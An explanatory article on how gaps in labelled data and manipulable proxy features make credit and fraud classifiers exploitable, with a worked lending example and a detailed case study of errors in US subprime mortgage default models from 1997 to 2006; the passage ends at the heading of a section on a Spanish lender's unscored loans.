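# How gaps in training data and proxy features make credit and fraud models exploitable

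## How these models learn, and when an error can be exploited

Lenders and payment firms use statistical models called *classifiers* to decide which loans to make and which payments to let through. A classifier turns the recorded features of an applicant or a payment into a score for the chance of a bad outcome, usually default in lending and fraud in payments. The firm accepts those that score below a set *threshold* and refuses the rest.

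Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large US retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the country's largest banks and card issuers used it. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) lists low cost as one attraction, since a lender that has paid for a model can score a few million cases for little more than a few hundred. The report also notes that a model treats the same information the same way every time, while loan officers do not. Both properties help people who want approval for a loan or payment that the firm should refuse. If a model approves a profile once, it will approve the same profile again, however many times someone reproduces it.

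All credit and fraud models make mistakes, but most of these mistakes cannot be exploited. A borrower who looks safe may fall ill and default, for example, but nobody plans this. Someone looking for mistakes to exploit can find them where the training data lack important examples of default or fraud, or where the model relies on a feature that people can change without changing the risk.

### How a lender builds a default model

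The builder takes a sample of credit records as they stood on one date and checks what had happened to the accounts by a later date. The recorded outcome, such as "repaid", "defaulted" or "fraud", is the *label*, and the time between the two dates is the outcome window. The Federal Reserve reports that VantageScore, which the three national US credit bureaus developed jointly, used a 24-month window, from June 2003 to June 2005. The Federal Reserve's own model used 18 months. By convention, an account usually counts as bad if a payment is at least 90 days late or something worse has happened, such as bankruptcy.

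The builder then turns the raw records into features. Credit records can yield hundreds of them, of which a typical model keeps eight to fifteen. A continuous quantity becomes a set of ranges. Credit utilisation, the balance on an account divided by its limit, might become "above 90 percent", "50 to 90 percent" and "below 50 percent". Each range carries a number of points, and the points usually come from a logistic regression:

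log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the chance of a bad outcome, the x's record which range the applicant falls into on each feature, and the b's are weights that the builder fits to the labels. Because the model adds the terms together, strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another. This is a sensible way to treat people with mixed records, but it also means that one easily improved feature can move an otherwise weak applicant past the approval cutoff.

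Before using the model, the builder tests it on a hold-out sample, a part of the original data that was not used to fit the model. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any score between the cumulative shares of good and bad accounts. It runs from 0 for a useless score to 100 for a perfect one. Because the hold-out sample comes from the original data, any kind of borrower missing from that data is also missing from the test.

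US credit scores run in the opposite direction to the score defined above, with high numbers for safe borrowers. Figures that the Federal Reserve took from Fair Isaac, the firm behind the FICO score, show how far they separate people: about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among holders scoring below 520, and under 1 percent among those at 760 or more. No universal threshold exists. Each lender sets its own, and the right place depends on what the two possible errors cost. If a repaid loan earns g and a default costs L, lending to a person pays when (1 − p)g is greater than pL, which means when

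p < g / (g + L).

A default usually costs many times what a repaid loan earns, so a careful lender refuses many people who would probably have repaid. Refusing them costs less than accepting a group that is much riskier than its scores suggest. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter dated 2007 in the examiners' manual of the US deposit insurer and bank supervisor, describes how the second error happens. The model wrongly treats a certain score as acceptable, the bank lends to everyone who has it, and the losses hurt the bank's earnings, capital and liquidity.

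A payment fraud model works the same way, but faster. The firm scores each payment moments before it goes through, using features such as the amount, the payee, the device and the customer's recent spending. The label arrives later, when a customer disputes the payment or an investigator confirms the fraud. Frauds are a small fraction of all payments, so the data contains few examples of them, and even a low rate of false alarms interrupts many genuine customers. A missed fraud costs more when the amount is larger, so the firm has reason to tolerate less risk on a large transfer than on a small purchase.

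### Where the labelled data run out

*Training coverage* is the extent to which the labelled data include the kinds of bad cases, with the combinations of features, that the model will meet in use. Sample size is a poor guide to coverage. A traditional rule of thumb, which the Federal Reserve repeats, is to use at least 1,500 bad accounts. But a scorecard with twelve features of three ranges each has 531,441 possible combinations, and 1,500 bad accounts can occupy at most 1,500 of them. The scorecard scores the remaining combinations by adding up points that the regression estimated from other combinations. This works well when the people in those remaining combinations resemble people in neighbouring ones, but it gives no protection against someone who chose a combination because the data contained no bad accounts there.

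The lender's own decisions cause one of the gaps. A refused applicant never gets a loan to repay or default on, and so leaves no label. Labels are called *selective* when the decision itself determines which outcomes are observed. Kiefer and Larson (2004), in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, examined whether this makes models built only on granted loans less valuable than they should be. They also studied "reject inference", a family of methods that add refused applicants' characteristics to the model. Because there is no record of how those applicants would have performed, the methods must make assumptions about the missing outcomes. A lender can observe these outcomes only by making some loans it would normally refuse, for example by accepting a random share of applicants. Fraud models have a similar gap, since a firm that blocks a payment may never find out whether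 it was genuine.

Labels also arrive late. The features in the VantageScore sample described people as of June 2003, so the sample could not reflect a method of changing those features that appeared that July. The outcomes were not complete until two years later. Payment labels arrive sooner, but a firm still has to wait for customers to read their statements.

Some labels are wrong. A person who borrows with no intention of repaying may be labeled a defaulter, just like someone who lost a job, so the model has no separate fraud cases to learn from. A small fraudulent payment stays recorded as genuine if the customer overlooks it, and a customer who disputes a family member's purchase may cause it to be recorded as fraud. Credit records are also incomplete, because US creditors report to the bureaus voluntarily and some leave items out.

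Models have no labeled examples to learn from when a product is new or economic conditions are unfamiliar. The FDIC expects banks to retest a model before using it for a purpose other than the intended one. Builders typically re-estimate generic credit scores every couple of years, and sooner after a turbulent period. The same problem arises for individual borrowers with a *thin file*, a credit record with few accounts or a short history. The conventional FICO model often could not score these people, and any model that does score them has little data to use.

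### Causal features and proxy features

A *causal feature* is one that affects the outcome. Debt relative to income is an example, since a borrower who pays off half the debt will find the rest easier to repay. A *proxy feature* predicts the outcome through correlation, and a person can change it without changing the outcome. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. That number correlates with success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy more and leave them unread.

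Credit files contain features of the same sort. Fair Isaac estimates that length of credit history accounts for about 15 percent of the FICO score's predictive accuracy. Most people with old accounts have handled debt for years, and that experience makes them safer borrowers. Attaching an old account to someone else's file lengthens the recorded history without giving that person the experience. A score can even change when the borrower has done nothing. The FDIC explains that if a bank fails to report a card's limit, the model may use the highest past balance instead, which can inflate utilisation and lower the score even though the borrower's risk hasn't changed.

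How the person makes the change also matters. A borrower can lower utilisation by paying down the card, which reduces a real debt, or by getting a higher limit, which may change nothing except the ratio. Sorting features into "causal" and "proxy" is therefore only a start, and a lender also has to ask which actions could produce each value.

Whether an error can be exploited also depends on who controls the feature's value. A *mutable feature* is one that the applicant or payer can change, unlike one held by the bank or credit bureau. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer whose model includes the number of safety features, which affects claims, and the colour of the car, which only correlates with them. In the paper's simulations, an opponent could change some of the variables. A predictor that used every variable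 did well when only small changes were allowed, but its error rose sharply as the permitted changes grew. With linear relations, a predictor that used only causes of the outcome kept a constant error. The best results came from adding some variables that were not causes but that the opponent could not change. So a feature that merely correlates with default is still useful to a lender if applicants cannot change it.

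In the same simulations, when the relations were non-linear and the predictor was fitted to a finite sample, the opponent could push the inputs towards regions where the fitted curve differed from the true one. This happened even to predictors based on causes. More training data made those predictors more stable, but the predictor that used every variable, including proxies, stayed unstable.

"Proxy" has another meaning in discrimination law, where it refers to a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one such as race or sex. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars credit-scoring systems that consider age from using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex or marital status. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Credit Scores not Proxies for Loan Discrimination, Says Fed Report* (2007) uses the word in this legal sense. The Federal Reserve had found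 that credit scores predicted risk for all major demographic groups, but this correlation doesn't show whether people can change their scores at will. A neighbourhood may stand in for race but be expensive to change, whereas a rented account may cost very little and have nothing to do with race. From here on, "proxy feature" means one that people can change without changing the risk.

### The condition for an exploitable fault

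An *exploitable fault* is a model error that someone can reach on purpose for less than they gain by it. Write s(x) for the score of a person with features x, t for the threshold, c(x, x′) for the cost of changing the features from x to x′, and G for the value of acceptance to that person. The fault exists when all of the following hold:

- s(x) ≥ t and s(x′) < t, so that the change turns a refusal into an acceptance
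- c(x, x′) < G
- the person's true chance of a bad outcome is the same at x′ as it was at x.

The term c is the *manipulation cost*, which covers money, effort and risk, including the risk of prosecution. It can also include lost usefulness. A spammer can delete the link from a message, for example, but the message then earns nothing. G also varies between people. An honest applicant gains the use of the money for a while, less the interest. A person who plans never to repay the same loan gains the whole sum, so faking a feature can be worthwhile for them even at a manipulation cost far too high for an ordinary applicant.

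*Evasion* means exploiting such a fault by changing the inputs to a finished model so that a bad case gets a good score. The last line of the condition separates evasion from real improvement. If an applicant pays down a debt in order to pass, and becomes a safer borrower by doing so, the lender has lost nothing. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines this distinction by the average true outcome. A classifier encourages improvement if that average rises after people respond to it, and gaming if it does not.

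### Publishing the rule first: strategic classification

Ordinary machine learning assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Hardt and colleagues replaced that assumption with a game between two players. A "Jury" publishes a classifier. A "Contestant", who knows the classifier and the cost of every change, then decides whether to alter the features. Acceptance is worth +1 and refusal −1, so the most that a change can gain is 2, and the Contestant moves only if the cost is less than 2. The Jury scores a success when its decision on the altered features matches the right answer for the *original* ones:

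payoff to the Jury = Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ]

where h is the true classification, f the published classifier and Δ(x) the features after the Contestant's best response.

For one broad class of costs, a computer can efficiently find a near-optimal strategy for the Jury. In the simplest version, each state has a price, and moving between states costs the difference in price, as it does with books. The Jury then raises its threshold by as much as the value of the prize would buy. Suppose a place at the school is worth the price of 100 books, and the school wants children from homes with more than 50. It should require 150. A home with 51 books will buy the other 99, but a home with 50 won't, because it would have to spend as much as the place is worth.

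The paper tested the method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the spammers' responses were simulated, and the paper calls its cost figures rather arbitrary, so the test gives little evidence of how real spammers would have reacted.

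The problem becomes much harder when manipulation costs are less orderly. The original paper proved that for general costs, even a close approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard to find, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats strategic classification as one case of models that change the data they predict, shows that even locally best classifiers are hard to find. Lenders must work with approximations, such as an estimator tried on phone data in Kenya that accounts for manipulation costs while fitting the weights.

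A higher threshold also burdens honest people. The household with 51 books deserved its place from the start but still had to buy 99 more. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. They note that creditworthy Americans already open credit lines just to raise their scores. They prove that, when costs rise with the quality of the outcome, an institution that gains accuracy by raising its threshold against gaming also increases the social burden. This burden can fall hardest on groups already at a disadvantage.

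Research since the original model suggests that dropping every proxy could remove useful incentives. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier uses only a non-causal feature and still brings about improvement, because the easiest way to raise that feature also raises a causal one. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, argue more generally that proxies can be good incentives as well as good predictors. Whether a proxy encourages improvement depends on the easiest way to raise it. If waiting were the only way to get an old account, scoring account age would reward patience. But an applicant who can rent an old account can raise their score without becoming less risky. Telling these situations apart takes causal knowledge, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement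 is at least as hard as discovering the causal relations among the variables.

A lender also cannot rely on keeping its model secret. Hardt and colleagues observe that details leak, and that outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

Strategic response differs from ordinary drift, in which the population changes for reasons unrelated to the model, as when a recession raises defaults whichever features the lender uses. Strategic response also differs from random error, the scatter that remains when the model has estimated every group's risk correctly, because applicants can't choose to benefit from that scatter. When people respond to the rule itself, changing the rule changes what they do. They also tend to stop just inside the threshold, since going further would take more effort or money and gain them nothing. A cluster of new applicants barely over the threshold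 is therefore more suspicious than a general rise in defaults.

### A worked example with 1,000 applicants

In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants. Half of them have an old account on their credit file, and 5 percent of these would default on a loan. Of the other 500, 20 percent would default. A repaid loan earns 8 and a default costs 60, so lending is profitable on average when the chance of default is below 8/68, or about 11.8 percent. The lender accepts the first group and refuses the second. Of the 500 loans, 475 earn 8 each and 25 lose 60 each, for a profit of 2,300.

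Now suppose 100 people from the second group each rent an old account. Their files look like those of the first group, so the lender accepts them. They still default at 20 percent, so 80 repay, 20 do not, and the lender loses 560 overall.

In another version, nobody rents, but 50 fraudsters of a kind absent from the training data copy the accepted profile. All 50 default, at a cost of 3,000.

| What happens | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
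|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender accepts only the first group | 500 | 25 | 5% | 2,300 |
| 100 of the second group rent an old account | 600 | 45 | 7.5% | 1,740 |
| 50 fraudsters copy the accepted profile | 550 | 75 | 13.6% | −700 |
| The lender accepts all 1,000 original applicants | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% | −500 |

Even before anyone cheats, accuracy is a poor guide to profit because it counts all errors equally, while accepting a borrower who defaults costs seven and a half times as much as rejecting one who would repay. A lender that accepts everybody is right about the 875 who repay, an accuracy of 87.5 percent, but loses 500. A lender that accepts only the first group correctly accepts 475 good borrowers and rejects 100 bad ones, an accuracy of 57.5 percent, but makes 2,300.

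The renters exploit a proxy feature, but the data cover them. The lender had measured their 20 percent default rate and could have worked out the worst case. Each renter costs it 5.6 on average, so 411 of them would wipe out the profit, and if all 500 rented, the lender would lose 500, as the last row shows. With fewer than 411 renters, the feature is worth keeping, because without it the lender would face a single pool with a default rate of 12.5 percent, above the break-even point, and would make no loans.

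The past data put no such limit on the fraudsters. An average over past cases weights each kind of case by how common it was, and this kind had not occurred. The lender's estimates for both original groups were exactly right, and a hold-out test would have confirmed them. If fraudsters make up a share q of the accepted applicants, the default rate becomes (1 − q) × 5% + q × 100%, and the fraudsters decide how large q is. Thirty-nine of them are enough to turn the profit into a loss, and each additional one costs the lender another 60 until it notices. If the lender counts a loan as bad only after 90 days without payment, it judges everyone who applies in the meantime by the same rule.

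## US subprime mortgage default models, 1997 to 2006

Default models also guide people who buy loans from lenders. Between 1997 and 2006, US lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages to investors, and the investors and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate the losses. "Subprime" has no agreed definition, but it broadly means lending to people with a recent problem on their credit record. The models badly underestimated how many of these borrowers would default, partly because house prices fell. Some economists argue that lenders also contributed to the error, because they could sell investors worse loans without changing anything that the models measured.

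### Securitisation, hard information and soft information

*Securitisation* turns loans into securities that investors can trade. A lender sells its mortgages to an arranger, often an investment bank, which pools them and issues bonds that are paid from the borrowers' repayments. The bonds come in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one, usually rated AAA, loses money only after every tranche below it has lost its full value. The lender gets cash to lend again, and the investors take on the risk of default.

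Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied how this transfer of risk affected default models. Their argument depends on the difference between hard and soft information. *Hard information* is anything an outsider can verify about a borrower, such as the FICO credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns but cannot easily document, such as how secure a borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming (University of Michigan News, *Subprime mortgage crisis*). A loan officer may also find out that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

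A FICO score doesn't include income or assets. Borrowers with "full documentation" provide proof of both, which gives the lender some of the missing hard information. "Low-documentation" borrowers provide no proof of income and sometimes none of assets, so the lender has to rely more on the loan officer's judgement.

### How borrowers got worse while their files stayed the same

Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Eighty of them have a 10 percent chance of default. The other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50 percent chance. (These numbers are invented.)

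Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same ratio, but 20 of them are worse risks than those two numbers show. A lender that will keep the loans has good reason to pay a loan officer to find those 20 and turn them away. It makes the other 80 loans, and 8 default. Anyone who fits a model to these loans will conclude that people with this score and ratio default 10 percent of the time.

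Now suppose the lender will sell the loans. Investors can check the score and the ratio, but not what the loan officer learned, so they pay the same price for every loan. The lender would have to spend money to identify the 20 applicants, and would lose 20 sales by turning them away. It therefore stops checking and lends to all 100. Eighteen default, while the model still predicts 10.

The original data had a gap that the features didn't reveal. The 20 weak applicants had been there all along, but the data had no repayment outcomes for them because lenders had refused them. Lenders based those refusals on facts that no one recorded, so a refused applicant and an accepted one could have identical files.

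Rajan and his co-authors formalized this reasoning. In their model, a lender sees a hard signal about each applicant for free, can pay a cost c for a soft signal, and must sell each loan with probability α. When α is low enough, the lender pays for the soft signal on applicants whose hard signal is weak but not disqualifying, but when α is high enough, it never pays for it. Applicants with a strong hard signal get loans on the same terms in both cases, so an old default model should keep working for them but fail for applicants with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios.

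In this theory, investors realize that lenders have stopped checking, and they pay less for the loans. Unexpected losses fall on anyone who keeps applying the old statistical relation.

Here, the same features come to describe riskier borrowers, and no borrower has to fake anything. In the exploitable faults described in the previous section, a person changed their features from x to x′. The manipulation cost for the lender is negative, because skipping the checks saves c on every loan.

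### What interest rates showed about screening

To test the theory, Rajan and colleagues used a commercial database that covered more than 90 percent of securitised subprime loans. They reported results for first-time purchases of owner-occupied homes, with 24,067 loans from 1997 and a peak of 793,725 from 2005. Over the period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. They treated 1997 to 2000 as the low-securitisation period, when the share averaged about 35 percent, and 2001 onwards as the high-securitisation period, when it averaged about 70 percent.

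Soft information, which is what a lender knows about a borrower beyond what is in the file, leaves no record, but it can affect interest rates. A lender that has it will charge different rates to people with similar files. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and about 50 percent in 2006. Rates for people with the same score also moved closer together, by about 6.8 percent a year for scores under 600 and about 2.5 percent a year for higher ones. One would expect both changes if lenders had stopped using what their loan officers knew, particularly about weaker borrowers.

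Default predictions got worse, so more accurate credit scores probably don't explain why interest rates became more closely tied to the scores. More accurate scores should have improved the predictions.

### The default model and its errors

The researchers then built their own default model, similar in approach to one that the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) used. It was a logistic regression fitted to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. The features were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the mortgage type and whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment. Each feature had separate weights for full-documentation and low-documentation loans. A loan counted as bad if the borrower defaulted within 24 months.

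They kept the weights fixed and applied the model to loans from later years. The first three columns of figures below come from this test, with the predicted rate calculated as the actual rate minus the error. The last two show the errors of separate models, refitted for each year using all earlier loans.

| Year of loan | Predicted default rate (%) | Actual default rate (%) | Error (points) | Refitted model: error on low-documentation loans | Refitted model: error on full-documentation loans |
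|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 6.1 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

The model underpredicted defaults every year, and by more each year. For 2006 loans, it missed more than three quarters of the defaults. This figure understates the error because the data ended in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans had been outstanding for 24 months.

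Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted default rate fell by half, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639. The borrowers appeared to be getting safer by the measures investors could see.

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most, rising as credit scores fell and as loan-to-value ratios rose. Among 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points higher was associated with an error about a third smaller. From 2003 the errors were also larger for low-documentation loans than for full-documentation loans, and by 2006 they were twice as large. Both kinds of loan came from much the same places, and about 82 percent of the zip codes with the most loans were the same for both, so local unemployment or house prices cannot easily explain the difference.

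As a check, the researchers fitted the model to low-documentation loans from the first years of the data and predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Such a model could therefore predict the next year's defaults reasonably well as long as lenders behaved as before.

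The evidence has weaknesses. In 2001 and 2002 the model was no worse on low-documentation loans than on others, although securitisation was already growing, so something else probably caused part of the early error. The study also had no figures for how much each lender securitised. It compared years across the whole market, and other things changed over those years too.

The researchers considered two other explanations for the errors and found evidence against both. One was that securitisation made money cheaper for lenders, who could then afford to knowingly take on riskier borrowers. Those lenders should have charged riskier borrowers more, which would have spread rates out, but rates converged. The other was that borrowers might have inflated their credit scores, for instance by joining someone else's card account as an authorised user. An artificial rise should fade soon after the loan,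 so the researchers looked for falling scores in a second dataset. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to see a fall within a year, and documentation made no difference, neither of which fits the pattern of errors.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) published a revised version of the paper under the same title. It describes the lenders' incentive more broadly, as a reason to make loans that looked good on whatever was reported to investors, even when unreported facts suggested otherwise. It also reports that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew. If a lender has investigated the borrower, the rate it sets reflects some of what it found. Once lenders set rates from the reported features alone, the rate adds little to the information investors already have.

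### The Lucas critique applied to default models

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour. Rajan and colleagues conclude that this critique also applies to default models. The link between a credit score and default depended partly on how carefully lenders checked people with that score, so it changed when lenders' incentives changed.

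After a model fails, the builder often collects a longer history that includes more extreme cases. The working paper warns that this can make predictions worse if lenders have changed how they choose borrowers, because the added loans were chosen in the old way. Fitting a model to the new loans works until incentives change again, but at first the builder has too few outcomes to know how much has changed. The paper advises investors and regulators to be especially conservative during that time.

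The critique also applies to regulation. Under the Basel II rules, a bank's required capital depends partly on default models, either its own or those of rating agencies. If the models don't account for a change in how lenders choose borrowers, banks will hold too little capital against those loans.

### What the rating agencies' data lacked

Rating agencies had to assess pools too large for anyone to read loan by loan. Frank Raiter, who had headed residential mortgage ratings at S&P, described the process in a written statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. An arranger sent the agency a file with at least 85 data items on each loan. By 2003 a file typically covered a thousand loans, and a pool of home equity loans could contain ten thousand or more. The model estimated how each loan would perform and added up the results. The agency used these to work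 out the credit enhancement, which is the cushion against losses that a tranche needed to earn its rating.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), found that Moody's and S&P lacked adequate data to predict the performance of high-risk mortgages, including subprime, interest-only and option adjustable-rate loans. An interest-only borrower repays none of the principal for the first few years, and an option adjustable-rate borrower can choose among several monthly payments, including one too small to cover the interest. Data on older, conventional loans could not show how borrowers would cope when payments on these loans rose.

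S&P could have narrowed this gap. Raiter told the subcommittee that senior management had no interest in paying to update the model with new loan data. He said S&P often already rated 92 percent or more of the market, so a better model would bring in no extra revenue. In the Senate report, the subcommittee also criticised both agencies' assumptions about correlation, meaning how likely mortgages are to default together. Pooling many mortgages gives much less protection when the same fall in house prices hits every borrower than when defaults are independent.

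Moody's had difficulty modelling subprime losses partly because it had no data from a comparable downturn. From 2005, Roger Stein led the group that built M3 Subprime, the firm's model for subprime pools. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*, he said the losses that the model produced from historical data were too low, even on average, to match the risks that Moody's analysts saw. For extreme losses, the historical data "provided no guidance". He said the national fall in house prices was deeper than any since the changes in banking regulation. Even after the crisis, he added, experiments that included the latest data could not produce large enough extreme losses from history alone.

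Moody's adjusted its model to match its analysts' judgment. The model ran each pool of mortgages through 1,250 economic scenarios. To set the cushion for the top rating, Aaa, Moody's multiplied the worst loss from these scenarios by a factor of more than two. It chose the factor so that the results would match what the analysts thought appropriate for a set of representative pools. The staff also adjusted the model to treat loans with weaker documentation as riskier than the data implied.

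One of Stein's adjustments shows how rising house prices had distorted the labels. When prices rise, a borrower in difficulty can often sell the house or refinance, so a very risky loan may leave the pool early and be labelled as repaid. Moody's staff lowered the model's rate of early repayment and made that rate respond less to rising prices, which kept more of the risky borrowers in the pool, where they could default. They had recognised the direction of the error but had no record of a comparable national fall in house prices from which to estimate its size, so they used their own judgement.

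That judgement does not seem to have tracked the new loans closely. Rajan and his co-authors compared the cushion beneath the AAA tranches with the errors of their own default model, using pools from 2005 and 2006 in which at least 30 percent of loans had low documentation. An agency that had noticed the loans getting worse would have required thicker cushions where the errors were largest, but the researchers found at best a weak relation. In November 2007 S&P raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60 percent. By then an index of contracts insuring AAA subprime tranches was partway through a fall of about 45 percent in eight months.

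### Whether arrangers shaped pools to suit the models

Arrangers had a motive and some of the means to exploit the rating models. A higher rating made a tranche easier to sell, and Stein said one purpose of M3 Subprime was to show issuers and investors what drove Moody's ratings. An arranger who knew which features counted could have filled a pool with loans that scored well on those features but were weak in other ways.

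In the Senate material, the best-documented way the agencies were exploited is commercial pressure. The subcommittee's list of causes for the inaccurate ratings, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, includes the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from investment banks to inflate ratings. In a March 2005 email published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, an S&P employee complained that a new version of the model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans were thought to be less risky than subprime.) The employee also wrote that S&P had known for some time that some of its required cushions were too low.

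An issuer can exploit a rating model without pressing the agency to weaken it, by finding a profile that the model misjudges. The *New York Times* reported in 2010 that the New York attorney general was investigating claims that eight large issuers had done this. The claims included reverse-engineering the rating models, in some cases with help from former agency employees, and misreporting information about the mortgages. The investigation does not prove these claims, so the extent of deliberate pool selection remains uncertain.

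### The 620 cutoff

A sharper test of whether securitisation made lenders careless would compare nearly identical borrowers, some of whose loans were easier to sell. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) argues that borrowers just above and below a FICO score of 620 fit this description. According to the paper, investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans more readily if the borrower scored at least 620. A borrower at 621 is hardly any safer than one at 619, but the lender could expect to sell the first loan more easily and so had less reason to check it.

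If lenders had checked borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620 equally, loans just above it should have defaulted slightly less often. Keys and colleagues found that, among securitised loans, those just above 620 were easier to sell but defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below, which had a similar risk profile. They found this effect only among loans where a lender's own checks could matter and soft information determined whether the borrower was a good risk. They also tested and rejected the possibility that lenders changed their checks at 620 for reasons unrelated to securitisation.

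Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at the credit score cutoff of 620 but explain the jump differently. They trace the cutoff to the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, these companies published research in the 1990s that associated about half of defaults with scores below 620. Lenders then adopted 620 as a cutoff and examined applicants with lower scores more carefully.

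A lender might check applicants less closely above a certain credit score even if it planned to keep every loan rather than securitise it. Checking an applicant takes about as much work at any score, but it uncovers more bad risks among low scorers. Above some score, the checks are no longer worth the expense, so people just above it get less scrutiny and default more often than those just below.

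The two explanations differ on whether loans above 620 were easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman report in *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014) that lenders changed their screening at credit-score cutoffs even where the probability of securitisation did not change, and conclude that the cutoffs cannot show whether securitisation made lenders careless. Keys and his co-authors had objected that an earlier version of the paper wrongly combined loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private securitisers, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) responded with another study, and their 2014 article kept the original conclusion.

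In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on prime and subprime mortgages, including loans that banks had kept. They found that securitisation affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Lenders changed their decisions on features they did not report to investors, as the theory of soft information would predict.

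On both accounts, lenders checked borrowers just above a credit score of 620 less carefully, so a model that treats default risk as falling smoothly with the score will underestimate those borrowers' risk. The dispute matters for deciding whether lenders exploited the model. On Bubb and Kaufman's account, lenders were only saving effort where they thought checks were not worthwhile, and would have done the same with their own money at stake.

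### How much was strategy and how much was house prices

Falling house prices cannot explain the errors on the earlier loans. The national house-price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, so for loans made from 2001 to 2004, national prices were no lower after 24 months than when the loans were made. The default models still underpredicted defaults on these loans. When Rajan and his co-authors added house prices to the model, the errors for these years hardly changed, and for 2002 and 2003 they grew slightly.

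The model's errors were much larger for loans from 2005 and 2006, and house prices matter a great deal for these loans. The model's inputs included the actual change in house prices in each borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

| | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate (%) | 21.1 | 33.2 |
| Error of the model fitted to 1997–2000 (points) | 14.7 | 25.5 |
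| Error after refitting with all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Error after also adding actual house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

When the error is measured against the refitted model, house prices explain about 40 percent of it for 2005 loans and about 60 percent for 2006 loans. The remainder includes any change in borrowers or loans that the features missed, whatever the lenders' motives, so it can't all be attributed to strategic behavior. The model also learned the effect of house prices mainly from years when they rose, and it may have underestimated how much a steep fall would raise defaults. Statewide averages also hide deeper local falls.

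The remaining error could also understate the effect of lenders' behavior. Refitting removed about 6 points of error for 2005 loans and 10 for 2006 loans, and some of that may reflect worse screening that had already shown up in the newer data. A forecaster at the time could not have reduced the error by this much, because the two-year outcomes of loans made in 2005 were not complete until 2007, after lenders had sold or kept the last of the 2006 loans.

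The two causes also made each other worse. While prices rose, a borrower whom a careful lender would have refused could often sell or refinance before defaulting, and lenders' neglect of soft information cost investors relatively little. When prices fell, such borrowers could no longer do this, and the pools contained more of them. According to the working paper, part of its errors may come from this interaction, which it does not measure.

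The fall in house prices was probably the largest single cause of the extreme errors on 2006 loans, while weaker screening is a plausible cause of the smaller errors that had been growing since 2001. Most market participants had considered a fall in prices unlikely, and one rating agency used this as a defence in its reply to the Senate report. In the reply, which HousingWire published, the agency said it regretted that it had failed, along with many others, to predict how fast and how far the housing market would fall. But before the downturn, S&P could have found the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004 in the repayment records that its managers had declined to pay to use.

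## A lender that accepted applicants its model would refuse

Lenders have no repayment records for applicants they refuse. Monedo, an online lender, collected some of this missing data in Spain by granting almost 2,000 loans without scoring the applicants. Two thirds of those borrowers fell at least three months behind on repayments. Researchers used their outcomes to measure how much a lender loses by building and testing its model only on people it has already accepted.

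### How refusals thin out the next training set

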